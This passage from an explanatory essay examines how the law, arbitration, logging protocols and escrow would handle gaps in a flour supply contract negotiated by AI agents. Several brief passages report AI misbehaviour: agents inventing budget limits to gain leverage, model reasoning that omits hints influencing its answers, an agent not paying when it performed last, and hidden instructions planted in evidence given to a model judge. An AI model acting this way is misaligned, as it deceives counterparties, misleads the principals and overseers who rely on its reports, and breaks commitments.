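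- **Squares, in natural language:** The players' conversation serves as the contract. Whenever a player moves, the judge rereads the conversation and decides whether the agreement covers that square.
- **Points, in code:** The players agree to share some of the points for finishing, and a program transfers them at the end.

The judge was Qwen-3-235B. The players were GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama Maverick, Llama Scout, Qwen-3-235B and Qwen-3-30B, all 2025 models well behind current ones. Each model played 80 boards against a copy of itself, with instructions to be selfish.

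| Contract | Both players finished | Share of the highest possible joint score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 77% |
| Squares, in code | 79% | 89% |
| Squares, in natural language | 57% | 75% |
| Points, in code | 62% | 78% |

Only three of the 1,155 moves that the judge approved under natural-language contracts fell outside the agreement, and in each case the judge had confused the square with a nearby one. This check covered only approved moves, so it does not show how often the judge wrongly refused a move.

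Natural-language contracts nevertheless did worse than no contract, especially on boards where each player needed the other. Both players finished on 46% of those boards with a natural-language contract, 61% without a contract, and 79% with a contract written as a coded list of squares. The amount each contract provided doesn't explain the gap between the two kinds. Each player needed two chips from the other, and both kinds provided about 1.3 on average, so the players had to arrange the rest during the game. Players with natural-language contracts accepted half as many of these further arrangements as players with coded contracts, 0.7 per game compared with 1.4. When they turned one down, they cited the existing contract as a reason 94% of the time, compared with 74% for players with coded contracts.

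The players treated an incomplete contract as if it were complete. The researchers think natural language makes models rely too heavily on the agreement. Another possible reason is that players with coded contracts had to read and confirm an exact list of squares, which may have made missing terms easier to notice. A written summary that both sides had to approve might have the same effect without code.

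CT-Bench shows that even an older model can apply a simple agreement accurately. It does not test whether a model can fill a gap, because the judge never supplied a missing term. If the agreement did not cover a square, the player had to pay for it.

### What AI arbitrators decide

The American Arbitration Association, a large private provider of arbitration, offers an AI Arbitrator. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), this is the first tool that a major arbitration institution has used to generate awards, and the association trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. It began with two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. The National Law Review reports a limit of $25,000 per claim.

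The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) set out the procedure:

1. Both parties agree to use the process and submit their arguments and evidence.
2. The AI summarises each side's submissions, and the parties comment on the summaries.
3. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
4. A human arbitrator, whom the AI selects from the association's list, approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

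A person therefore makes the final decision, but how much they really decide depends on how often they change the draft. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether reviewers confirmed or overturned the AI's decisions. Outsiders may never find out, because the association's rules require it to keep cases and awards confidential. Overreliance on AI can also lead to an award being set aside, as in a Canadian decision reported in Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*.

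Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator had not issued any awards by March 2026, partly because both parties have to agree to use it. In October 2025, the association had already advertised time savings of 20% to 25% and cost savings of more than 35% (American Arbitration Association, 2025). Those figures cannot come from completed AI-led cases, and they are not evidence that the awards are sound.

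The bakery and the mill would probably not use this service for a dispute over one week's flour, because filing a claim costs $2,500, which is more than either firm has at stake. They could ask an ordinary language model for a few cents, but they would have to agree on the model and the question, and nobody would review the answer.

### What would a model judge order in the flour case?

The flour contract is an ordinary supply contract, so a model judge would probably rely mostly on what such contracts usually provide. A seller that has promised goods at a fixed price normally bears any rise in its own costs and needs the buyer's consent to send a different grade. The judge would therefore most likely order the mill to deliver the promised flour at 400 euros a tonne, even though the substitute would be better for the two firms together.

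The wording of the question could change the result. Many commercial contracts suspend deliveries when an event outside the seller's control prevents them. If the mill's agent described the closure as such an event, the model might predict a clause of this kind, and neither firm would gain anything that week. If the bakery's agent pointed out that the mill could still get the flour at a higher cost, the model would be more likely to require delivery.

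The judge would probably not think of the substitute unless one of the agents suggested it. Nothing in the contract points to it, and the judge would not know what it costs the mill or is worth to the bakery. The agents could supply those figures, but each would have a reason to distort them. Even if the judge allowed the substitute, it might well leave the price at 400 euros, as the models did when they chose the listed price for the bottles.

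If the judge ordered the mill to deliver the promised flour, the agents could still agree on the substitute afterward. The order would then affect only how the two firms divided the gain. But the players in CT-Bench bargained less when a model judge applied their contract. If the two agents also took the judge's answer as final, the mill would send the promised flour and the firms would together lose 500 euros.

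## What can courts and arbitrators do with a contract no person wrote?

A model judge has only the authority that the bakery and the mill agree to give it, whereas a court can rule on their dispute even if one of them objects. Arbitration also needs both firms' consent, but a court will usually enforce the arbitrator's award. A court or an arbitrator would first have to decide whether a contract that neither owner has read binds the two firms, and then what it requires when a port closes.

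### Why the contract usually binds the principal

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under section 14, two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The necessary intention, according to the official comment, "flows from the programing and use of the machine", so the bakery's owner supplied it by putting the agent to work.

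The Act does much less about gaps. Section 14, as reproduced in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, leaves the contract's terms to whatever substantive law applies. The Act's special rule for errors protects only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with a machine and gets no chance to correct it, so the ordinary law of mistake applies when two AI agents deal with each other.

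The *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, which the UN's trade law commission (UNCITRAL) adopted in 2024 for countries to enact, takes a similar approach. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding whom an automated system's action belongs to. Without one, the action belongs to the person who uses the system to perform it, and a surprising outcome alone does not change this. The guide by UNCITRAL (2025) lists factors that help identify that person, such as who controls the system's settings and who benefits from the action.

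The Model Law also makes an exception that stops a party from relying on the other side's automated action if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. Suppose the bakery's agent agrees to pay 450 euros a tonne, although its mandate stops at 420. The mill cannot see the mandate and 450 euros is a believable price, so the bakery has to pay. At 4,000 euros a tonne, the mill should realise that the bakery did not expect its agent to agree to that price.

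Deborah DeMott, sole Reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, argues that an AI agent is a tool and not a legal agent of its developer or its user. Mik (2026) explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI*, a review of DeMott's article, that a legal agent owes duties of loyalty and can be liable for losses, but software is not a person and has no assets to pay with.

DeMott would still allow some use of apparent authority, the doctrine that protects outsiders who reasonably believe that an agent may act for its principal. Mik doubts this is necessary. If the software is a tool, its user is already responsible for what it does, and a customer of an online shop may not think of the shop and its bot as separate entities. The doctrine fits even less well when the outsider forming the belief is another AI agent.

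### Can software agree to anything?

Toomey (2026), in *Zombies, AI, and the "Objective" Theory of Contracts*, questions whether there is an agreement to enforce. Suppose one language model offers 1,000 widgets for 1,000 dollars and another accepts. Under the "objective" theory of contract, agreement is judged by outward signs, so the exchange looks like a binding contract. Toomey thinks this result is absurd. Words may mean nothing unless someone intends to communicate with them, and the usual reasons for enforcing promises, such as autonomy and reliance, all refer to people's mental states. On this view, the objective theory is only a rule of evidence, which courts use because people lie about what they privately meant.

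In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) defend the outward approach. Their main example is *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case in which a man signed a contract to sell his farm and later said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. Gervais and Nay conclude that whatever produces the signs of agreement need not have a mind, as long as the law can attribute those signs to someone who can bear responsibility.

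They also had two AI agents negotiate a software licence 100 times. Every session ended in agreement, and the contracts contained terms that neither agent's instructions had mentioned. The agents also invented budget limits and cost constraints to improve their position. Gervais and Nay argue that this unpredictability strengthens the case for binding the principals, who chose to delegate and usually know more than the counterparty about the software they use.

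Toomey's example is most convincing for two programs that exchange messages on nobody's behalf. The flour contract is different, because both owners set their agents to work and the mill may have bought grain in reliance on the deal. Hoffman, who co-wrote the hidden-term experiment, makes a similar objection in *Agentic...Zombies?*, which largely accepts Toomey's theory but points out that section 14 already answers the question of attribution. If owners could get out of contracts by blaming their agents, they would have a reason to use them more recklessly.

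So the flour contract very probably binds both firms. But the reasons it is binding do little to settle what the firms must do, because a person can accept responsibility for an agent's promises without having any view on what those promises mean when a port closes.

### What the law would supply in the week of the closure

If American law governs the flour contract, the sale falls under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, which covers sales of goods and supplies many missing terms. Under its open-price rule, section 2-305, parties can conclude a sale without settling the price, and the price is then a reasonable one at the time of delivery. This would help if the two agents switched to the substitute during the closure but never fixed a price for it. A court could look up what that grade was selling for, without needing to know what the substitute costs the mill or is worth to the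 bakery.

The original contract does have a price, so the mill would have to rely on section 2-615 instead. It excuses a seller when performance becomes impracticable because of an event that both sides had assumed, as a basis of the contract, would not occur. The official comment helps the mill a little, because the events it covers include the unforeseen shutdown of a major source of supply that causes a "marked increase in cost".

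Courts have been strict about how large that increase must be. In *Transatlantic Financing v. United States* (1966), a ship carrying wheat from Texas to Iran had to sail around Africa because the Suez Canal was closed. The detour added about $44,000, or 14%, to a voyage priced at $306,000, and the court refused to award the shipowner extra payment. In *Publicker v. Union Carbide* (1975), the court remarked that it knew of no case in which a cost increase of less than 100% had excused a seller. The mill's cost rose 34%, from 350 to 470 euros, so it would probably still owe the promised flour. If a court did excuse the mill, it would not have to deliver anything. Neither result leads to the substitute, which would be best for the two firms together.

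Section 2-612 of the Code, which applies because the flour arrives in weekly instalments, offers a less obvious route to the substitute. It lets the buyer reject a defective instalment only if the defect substantially reduces its value and the seller cannot cure it. Under the official comment, a price reduction can usually serve as a cure. The substitute is worth 60 euros (12%) less per tonne than the promised flour, so a court might make the bakery accept it at 340 euros a tonne. The bakery would then gain its usual 1,000 euros, and the mill would lose 200 euros instead of 700. The argument fails if the bakery cannot make its usual bread with the lower grade, since the loss of value would then be substantial.

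Where no specific rule fits, courts should supply a term that is reasonable in the circumstances, under section 204 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts. If the parties never agreed on the matter, the comment on this section recommends applying "community standards of fairness and policy" rather than trying to reconstruct an imaginary negotiation. That makes section 204 unusually suitable for contracts between AI agents, because a court can apply it without finding out what anybody intended.

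It gives little help with the amount, however. A price of 340 euros for the substitute would protect what the bakery was promised, while 400 euros would split the week's gain equally, and either could be called reasonable. Judges are also reluctant to write new prices into contracts. One did so in *ALCOA v. Essex* (1980), after the cost of making aluminium rose far beyond what the contract's price formula allowed for, but other courts have rarely followed that decision. An arbitrator may have more freedom. The American Arbitration Association's commercial rules allow any remedy the arbitrator considers just and equitable, within the scope of the parties' agreement.

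Every contract under the Code also carries a duty of good faith, which means honesty in fact and observing reasonable commercial standards of fair dealing. That duty would restrain a mill from using the word "flour" as an excuse to send the poor grade in an ordinary week. It wouldn't oblige the bakery to give up a right the contract clearly granted merely because the mill would benefit more.

### Defaults that most parties want, and defaults that make them speak

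Courts have some choice about which default rules to adopt, and one approach is to pick the term most parties would have chosen. Suppose that among 100 pairs of mills and bakeries, 70 would want a right to send the substitute and 30 would want strict delivery, and that the wrong rule costs a pair 25 euros a year. If lawyers are too expensive for anyone to opt out by writing a clause, the majority's rule wastes 30 × 25 = 750 euros a year and the minority's rule wastes 70 × 25 = 1,750. If an AI agent can write the clause for 2 euros, the pairs with the wrong rule will opt out, and the totals fall to 60 and 140 euros. Cheap drafting therefore makes the choice of default matter much less, provided the agents do opt out.

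In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts*, Ayres and Gertner (1989) argue that courts should sometimes choose a term that most parties would not want. This term, which they call a penalty default, is meant to give a party a reason to contract around it and, in doing so, reveal information to the other side or to the court.

Ayres and Gertner use the example of *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a mill's broken crankshaft late, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect them. A miller who has a lot to lose must therefore tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. Ayres and Gertner also explain why courts supply a missing price but usually not a missing quantity. The parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can work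 one out later, so the law gives them a strong reason to state it.

In the flour case, a strict delivery rule can work as a penalty default against the mill. If the mill has heard that the port is due for repairs, it can stay silent and risk losing 700 euros, or it can raise the repairs and bargain for a clause. A rule that excused the mill would reward it for staying silent.

AI agents should make penalty defaults work better in one respect, since they can look up every default rule and write an exception with little effort. But a penalty default only works if the party responds to the penalty. The agents in ContractSim wrote no contingency clauses until the researchers told them to consider some. If the mill's agent does the same, the strict rule will not prompt it to disclose anything, and the mill's owner will bear the loss from an omission the owner didn't know about.

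### Whose state of mind counts?

Some of these rules survive the absence of a human author better than others.

| Rule | What the court asks | Need for someone's state of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable price | What did such goods sell for? | Small, once the court finds that the parties meant to conclude a sale |
| Section 204 | What term is reasonable here? | Very small |
| Impracticability | Did the contract rest on an assumption that the port would stay open? | Some, though a court can infer the assumption from the type of deal |
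| Good faith | Was the party honest, and did it deal fairly? | Large for honesty, small for fair dealing |
| Mistake | What did each side believe, and did the other side know? | Large |
| Misunderstanding | What did each side mean by its words? | Large |

*Quoine v B2C2*, a 2020 decision of Singapore's Court of Appeal, shows how a court can handle mistake when programs trade with each other. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange cut off the program that supplied most of its price quotes. B2C2, a trading firm, had written its own software to use a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether when the market had too few orders to show a real price. The software sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin, roughly 250 times the normal rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

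Quoine argued that the contracts were void for mistake, because B2C2 must have known that nobody would willingly trade at such a price. No person at B2C2 was involved when the trades took place, so the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. A majority looked to the programmer and asked whether, up to the time of the trades, he had known or suspected that only someone making a mistake would accept such an offer, and had set the price to exploit that. He had not, so B2C2 won on the contract. One judge dissented and would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades.

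The majority's method relied on the software being deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always gave the same output. The programmer of B2C2's software had chosen the number 10 himself, whereas nobody chose the words of the flour contract. The company that trained the model had never heard of either firm, and the owners gave only a price limit and a quantity. The closest equivalent to B2C2's programmer is whoever wrote the mandate, but what that person knew may have no bearing on the disputed clause.

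The dissenting judge's test would be easier to apply. The Model Law's exception for surprises would be too, since it covers what the other party should have known as well as what it knew. The Model Law's drafters also considered a separate rule for determining a party's state of mind when software acts for it. UNCITRAL reports a suggestion that the system's design could reveal the party's state of mind, but the final text contains no such rule.

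In *Raffles v. Wichelhaus*, an 1864 English case, a buyer agreed to take cotton arriving from Bombay on a ship called the *Peerless*. Two ships of that name left Bombay, one in October and one in December. The buyer said he meant the first, the seller offered cotton from the second, and the court ruled for the buyer. Lawyers usually read the case to mean that there is no contract if each side reasonably meant something different by an essential term.

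The case is normally a curiosity, because trade custom or past dealings nearly always favour one meaning. Hoffman suggests in *Cross-Examining Agentic Commercial Agents* that it could become ordinary among AI agents that close one deal overnight with no shared history. Courts can choose a reading without knowing what anybody meant if there is enough context to show which one makes sense, but a deal between two unfamiliar agents may not provide it. The problem seems less serious for flour, which has established grades and trade usage, than for something like a custom dataset. If neither owner ever thought about substitutes, the flour case is not strictly a misunderstanding, because there were no two meanings to conflict.

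### What an agent's log can prove

If a person negotiated an ambiguous contract, a lawyer could ask that person what they understood at the time. A lawyer may not be able to learn the same thing from an agent's records. Hoffman warns that "a log of the agent's reasoning" can mean either a record of what the agent did or a faithful record of why it did it. The first kind covers the agent's instructions, the limits on its authority, the tools it used and the commitments it made, all with times and signatures. Companies are making good progress on this kind, but Hoffman doubts that the second exists for most current models.

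Research that Anthropic published in 2025 provides part of the evidence for this. The researchers planted hints that changed a model's answers, then checked whether its written reasoning mentioned them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them only about a quarter of the time. That model is old, and newer ones may do better, but Hoffman sees no guarantee of steady improvement because training can also push reasoning out of the visible text. Asking the agent afterwards doesn't solve the problem either, because it composes a new answer rather than retrieving a memory of the deal, and that answer may be different the next day.

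A record of actions can still be very useful. If the log showed that the mill's agent opened a notice about port repairs two days before the contract was made, that would weaken the mill's claim that the closure was unforeseen, whatever the agent's reasons for not mentioning it. If the AI agent were a legal agent, the law would normally treat what it knew as known to its principal. Mik urges caution about extending that rule to everything stored in a neural network. A court could instead attribute knowledge to the mill on the much narrower basis that its agent opened a particular document, which the court could check.

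The log also contains the mandate, and Arbel and Hoffman suggested that judges might look there for the owner's intention. But if a judge used the bakery's mandate to decide what "flour" means, the mill would be bound by an instruction it never saw, which the objective theory is supposed to prevent. A mandate is fairer evidence of meaning when both sides' mandates agree, or when one side had reason to know what the other's contained.

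Hoffman also drafts a clause under which prompts and reasoning logs are not terms of the contract and neither side may use them to interpret it. They remain available to prove fraud, to authenticate the record, or to show whether an agent exceeded its authority. The clause would save the cost of arguing over unreliable explanations, but it would also exclude the mandates, the only place where an owner had written anything down.

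### The Legal Context Protocol

The reliable part of the record is the subject of a new technical standard. The Legal Context Protocol, which the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched in June 2026, gives AI agents a common way to find and preserve the terms of a deal. Its founding contributors include Google and IBM. It works in these steps:

1. The seller puts a small file at a fixed address on its website. The only entry that the Legal Context Protocol's *The Standard* requires in this file is a link to the legal terms.
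2. The seller can add a fingerprint, which is a string of characters that a standard calculation produces from the document. Changing a single comma in the terms produces a different fingerprint.
3. The seller quotes the fingerprint before payment. The buyer's agent downloads the terms, calculates the fingerprint for itself, and stops if the two do not match.
4. The agent pays. The fingerprint goes into the payment record and the receipt, and each side keeps its own copy of the terms.
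5. For larger commitments, the seller can require the buyer's side to accept the terms with a digital signature.
6. The seller can also name the governing law and the body that will decide disputes, with a link to the exact dispute clause.

Reports differ on whether the protocol can delay a transaction. According to PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026), the protocol halts high-value or unfamiliar purchases until a person signs off. The American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* describes it as an audit trail that does not slow or block a transaction.

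The specification explains most of the difference. In version 1.4, a draft from before the launch, the Legal Context Protocol's *Level 3* advises that a person should review any commitment above a certain size, but lets the buyer decide whether to set a threshold and how high. *Appendix A* gives an example in which a buyer requires human approval above 10,000 dollars. Its agent wants to commit to spending 25,000 dollars a year, so the buyer's software passes the terms to an employee, who reads and approves them. The deal pauses because the buyer set up its software to do this. Four Pillars, a research firm that examined the files released at the launch, describes the same structure, in which everything beyond the link to the terms is optional.

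A threshold of this kind might not catch the flour contract. Each weekly order costs 4,000 euros, but a year of them costs 208,000, so the outcome depends on whether the threshold applies to each order or to the whole commitment. Even if the owner reviewed the contract, they would see no mention of ports and might well approve it.

The protocol would prove that the firms agreed on 10 tonnes a week at 400 euros a tonne, and on nothing else. The American Arbitration Association says the protocol neither standardises terms nor makes an agreement enforceable. The protocol can still reduce the harm from a gap by naming the forum, because the firms then know who will fill the gap.

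It may also change which gaps remain. The seller usually publishes the terms, so the mill's standard document might well include a clause on port closures that favors the mill. If the agents then negotiate changes, they need to put those changes into a new document with its own fingerprint. Otherwise, a court will have perfect proof of the published terms but only a chat log for the changes. According to Hoffman, disputes about which of several records is the real agreement are among the most likely to arise.

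### Is an answer worth what it costs?

The right to insist on the promised flour is worth 850 euros to the bakery in the week of the closure. If the owner expects a 60% chance of winning and cannot recover the costs, the bakery should spend at most 0.6 × 850 = 510 euros on the dispute. That would not pay for much of a lawyer's time, and it is well below the 2,500-dollar filing fee for the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

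Public adjudication of small automated deals can be cheaper where a government provides a suitable forum. The Canadian tribunal that ruled on Air Canada's chatbot awarded the customer about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, and its fees were 125 dollars. In the European Union, firms in different member states can use a written small claims procedure for disputes of up to 5,000 euros without hiring a lawyer.

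Delay is harder to avoid. The Air Canada customer waited more than a year after the flight for a ruling, and almost three years passed between the trades in *Quoine* and the final judgment. A port closure lasts a week, so no ordinary court will rule in time to determine which flour goes onto the lorry. It can only decide afterwards who pays whom. A clear rule can still help during the closure, because both agents can use it to predict what will happen if they fail to agree. The rules on impracticability and defective instalments are not that clear, at least for a 34% rise in costs and a 12% loss of value.

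Losses on many small deals can add up to enough to justify a lawsuit. Hoffman describes a company whose purchasing agent completes 12,000 transactions over a weekend and, because of a configuration error, accepts a clause that makes the company cover its suppliers' losses. On Monday, staff accept the goods and pay the invoices as usual. A principal that knowingly keeps the benefits of an unauthorised deal normally ratifies it, including terms it never read, so the company would have to argue that it did not know. If the clause costs an average of $50 per deal, $600,000 is at stake. Fingerprints would make such a case easier to manage because they show which deals used the same document.

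The bakery's dispute involves only one contract and one bad week. The Legal Context Protocol's *Level 4* itself describes resolving disputes after the fact as uneconomic for low-value, high-volume deals. It suggests that a trusted intermediary compare what was promised with what arrived, before or around the time of payment, and reserves escrow for commitments large enough to justify holding the money.

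## What can escrow settle, and what does it leave open?

A court would rule on the flour long after the port had reopened. Escrow takes effect earlier, because the bakery has already handed its money to an escrow holder when the flour arrives. For AI agents, the holder is usually a smart contract, which is a program that runs on a blockchain (a shared record that many computers keep and none controls). *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for commerce between AI agents, describes such a program as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court at once. The paper's example is a computing task whose result the program can check by itself, which the description fits quite well, though it fits a lorry of flour much less well.

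### An escrowed delivery, step by step

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, propose a standard for escrow between agents on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain. It was still a draft in late November 2026. A week's flour would go through these steps:

1. The bakery's agent opens a job. It names the mill's agent, a deadline, a description of the flour, and an evaluator who will decide whether the delivery is acceptable.
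2. The agents set the price at 4,000 euros, and the bakery's agent pays that amount into the program in a digital currency. The bakery can no longer withdraw it.
3. The mill delivers, and its agent submits a reference to the work, such as a fingerprint of the delivery papers.
4. If the evaluator approves, the program pays the mill, minus any fees. If the evaluator rejects, the program returns the full amount to the bakery.
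5. If the evaluator has not decided by the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund to the bakery.

The standard has no procedure for disputes, so a rejection or a refund at the deadline is final.

Escrow solves the problem of who goes first. Without it, a mill that delivers first risks 3,500 euros of flour on a bakery that may not pay, and a bakery that pays first may get no flour. In ContractSim, GPT-5.6 Sol often didn't pay when it was the last to perform. With the money in escrow, the mill earns 500 euros in an ordinary week if it delivers and nothing if it doesn't.

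That protection depends on who the evaluator is. The standard lets the buyer act as its own evaluator, which saves a fee but removes the protection, because the bakery's agent could take the flour, reject it and collect the refund. With an outside evaluator, even a satisfied bakery has to wait for the evaluator to release the money, and a user of the *ERC-8183* forum asks why the buyer can't release it itself.

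Escrow also ties up cash. If borrowing costs the bakery 6% a year, keeping 4,000 euros in escrow all year costs it 240 euros. That is a fair price if escrow prevents one unpaid delivery every 16 years or so, which seems likely between strangers and less likely between firms that have traded for a decade.

### How much do agents use it?

Many agents pay without escrow, often through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for an online service as part of its request. In the simplest version, the money goes straight to the seller. One project on ETHGlobal, a site for programming competitions, offers an escrow layer because, its makers say, x402 has no formal way to handle refunds or disputes.

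In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some of the few independent figures. They found 669 reviews of agents posted on the blockchain Base up to mid-May 2026 that cited an x402 payment. For 668 of them, the payment had gone into one shared escrow program, which belongs to a marketplace called the Agent Commerce Protocol. So agents do use escrow, but this is weak evidence of how often, because it covers only payments that reviewers cited.

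Two blog posts from companies that serve blockchain developers give larger numbers. Chatwin, in *ERC-8183 Explained*, claims that x402 has processed over $600 million since September 2025, and Noda (2026), in *ERC-8183*, claims that agents on Ethereum had already paid each other over $3 million without escrow. Xiong and colleagues explain that an x402 payment looks the same on the blockchain as other authorised transfers of its type, so counting those transfers gives only an upper limit on x402 payments.

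### The port closure under escrow

Suppose the evaluator is a program that approves only the named grade. In the week of the closure, the mill can spend 4,700 euros on the promised flour and collect 4,000, or spend 3,600 on the substitute and collect nothing. Unless it fears a lawsuit, it will send no flour. The bakery gets its money back, and the two firms miss out on the 800 euros they could have gained from the substitute.

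The program also weakens the bakery's right to insist on the promised flour, because it holds only money and can do nothing for the bakery except return it. Werbach and Cornell (2017) similarly argue in *Contracts Ex Machina* that no smart contract can force a builder to finish a house.

Some designs therefore make the seller pay in too. In *Quantifying Trust* (2026), a framework for managing the financial risks of AI agents, the agent that does the work posts collateral. Suppose the bakery receives the mill's deposit if no flour arrives. The mill would rather deliver the promised flour at a loss than forfeit a deposit above 700 euros. It would rather forfeit a deposit of 500 euros, so if the agents reach no deal, the bakery gains 500 and the mill loses 500. If they agree on the substitute and split the extra 800 euros equally, its price is 350 euros a tonne. That is between the 315 euros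 they reached when the bakery had the right to insist and the 400 they reached when the mill was free to walk away. Whoever sets the deposit therefore also decides how the firms will share the cost of unforeseen events.

The ERC-8183 program makes such bargaining awkward because nobody can change the price once the bakery has paid in. To reuse the money, the agents need the evaluator to reject the job, or they have to wait for the deadline. Otherwise, the bakery has to find another 3,500 euros for a second escrow while the first 4,000 stays locked.

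An evaluator with some discretion could accept the substitute as flour and release the payment, which would give each firm 400 euros. The evaluator would then be filling the gap in the contract, even if the firms had hired it only to check deliveries. But it can approve the substitute only after the mill has submitted it. If the mill cannot recover rejected flour, it gains 400 euros from an approval and loses 3,600 from a rejection, so sending the substitute makes sense only if the chance of approval is at least 90%. The evaluator would be far more useful if the mill could ask whether the substitute was acceptable before the lorry left.

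Under the basic standard, the evaluator must also pay either everything or nothing. A price of 340 euros a tonne, which would give the bakery its usual gain, requires a payment of 3,400 euros and a refund of 600, so the standard does not allow it. Other designs do allow partial payment. Fortytwo, for example, says the x402 escrow it sells pays out only what a service cost and returns the rest.

### What silence means

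Under ERC-8183, an evaluator who does nothing in effect decides for the buyer. BNB Chain's *BNBAgent SDK*, a toolkit that builds on the standard, reverses this default. After the mill submits its work, the bakery has a limited time to object, and silence counts as approval. If the bakery objects, a group of approved voters can reject the delivery.

The threat of losing the whole payment strongly deters the mill from sending poor flour, even if the bakery rarely checks. The poor grade costs the mill 3,400 euros for 10 tonnes. The mill earns 600 euros if the bakery accepts the poor flour, compared with 500 for flour of the agreed grade, and loses 3,400 if the bakery objects and wins. Cheating pays only if the bakery lets through more than 97.5% of poor deliveries, so checking one lorry in 20 at random would be enough to deter it.

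A bigger worry is that too few voters may act on a job. According to BNB Chain's diagram of the process, such a job ends in a refund once the deadline passes. If the process works that way in practice, a bakery that objects to good flour gets its money back whenever too few people vote. BNB Chain's launch post had described a different arrangement, in which an outside service called UMA would help verify the work.

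### Who should the evaluator be?

| Evaluator | Who decides an unforeseen case | Cost | Main way to corrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | Whoever wrote the test, in advance | Almost nothing | Pass the test without doing the job |
| Outside data feed | The feed's operator and whoever wrote the rule that uses it | Usually small | Falsify the data |
| Staked jurors | The majority of votes | Deposits, fees and often several days | Buy votes, or vote on one's own bets |
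| Named arbitrator | That person | A filing fee and working time | Offer a bribe or repeat business |
| Model judge | The model, and whoever chose it and worded the question | A few cents | Slant the evidence or hide instructions in it |

Fixed tests suit services that a program can measure. HackQuest's *Pact Network* advertises automatic refunds when a paid online service is too slow, unavailable or returns data in the wrong format. *Atomic ZK-Proof-Gated Settlement for x402 Agent Payments*, a design from August 2026, releases the money only in exchange for a cryptographic proof of the computation. Neither would catch an answer that was computed correctly and arrived on time but addressed the wrong question.

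A data feed lets the program respond to events elsewhere. In Werbach and Cornell's example, a farmer's insurance pays out if the temperature stays above 100 degrees for more than five days, and the program reads the daily high from a weather website. The parties have to trust whoever runs the feed. A similar feed could report that the port had closed, but somebody would still have to write the rule for what the mill may send in that case.

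Kleros, an online dispute service, draws jurors at random from people who have deposited its digital token. Jurors who vote against the majority lose part of their deposit. UMA uses a similar system, but everyone who holds its token can vote. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) describes UMA's process. Someone states an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set period of two hours to two days. A challenge leads to a vote, which takes another 48 to 96 hours. People challenge only about 1.5% of answers.

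At that speed, the bakery and the mill could have a decision before the port reopened. The low rate of challenges offers only limited reassurance, because UMA mostly settles bets on Polymarket, a betting site, where the answer is usually clear. The hard cases are more like gaps in a contract. For example, one market asked whether the company Strategy would sell any bitcoin by May 31, 2026. Strategy sold some before the deadline but disclosed the sale only afterwards, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale Puts UMA's Token-Voting Oracle* (2026). Challengers disputed two attempts to settle the market as "No", and the question went to a vote.

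Voters in such a system do best by predicting how the others will vote, which leads them to the truth when it is obvious. If a contract is silent, they may settle on the reading that is easiest to predict, which for the flour is probably the literal one. The parties' own wishes affect the vote only if voters expect other voters to care about them.

People with an interest in the result can also vote on it. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports that a Wall Street Journal analysis linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. *SoK* (2025), a survey of prediction markets, found that the 13 largest holders controlled more than 65% of UMA votes, enough to decide a question alone. It recommends secret ballots and, on appeal, larger panels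 with higher deposits.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, warns that escrow moves the need for trust from the other party to the evaluator. A seller could bribe the evaluator, secretly control it, or flood the pool of candidate evaluators with fake identities. The usual remedy is to require a deposit that the evaluator loses if it is dishonest. Another contributor to the *ERC-8183* forum says this loss has to exceed the gain from corruption.

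Deterring an evaluator from taking bribes can require a very large deposit. If a bribe of 2,000 euros has a one in ten chance of being discovered, the evaluator must stand to lose more than 20,000 euros, five times the value of the delivery. Gaps in the contract make bribery even harder to deter, because nobody can prove that a ruling on the substitute was dishonest if two honest evaluators might have disagreed about it.

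Under IETF's *ADRP* (2026), a draft protocol for disputes over agents' payments, an arbitrator signs a ruling that makes the software release, refund or split the money. An agent can flag a problem, but the flag expires unless the agent's principal confirms it. Only the principal can file a binding dispute, which requires a fee. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) would let either human experts or AI agents sit on the panel that hears a challenge.

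A model judge is by far the cheapest evaluator with any discretion, so it is the most likely choice for an order of a week's flour. It would favor conventional terms and would have to read documents written by the mill's agent.

### The cost of inflexibility

Lawyers raised the problem of rigid programs well before AI agents used them. Sklaroff (2017), in *Smart Contracts and the Cost of Inflexibility*, imagines a vendor who sends poor goods and wants to make up for it by giving the customer 60 more days to pay. Under an ordinary contract, the two can agree to this, even by word of mouth, but with a smart contract they have to write a new one unless the old one already contained the option.

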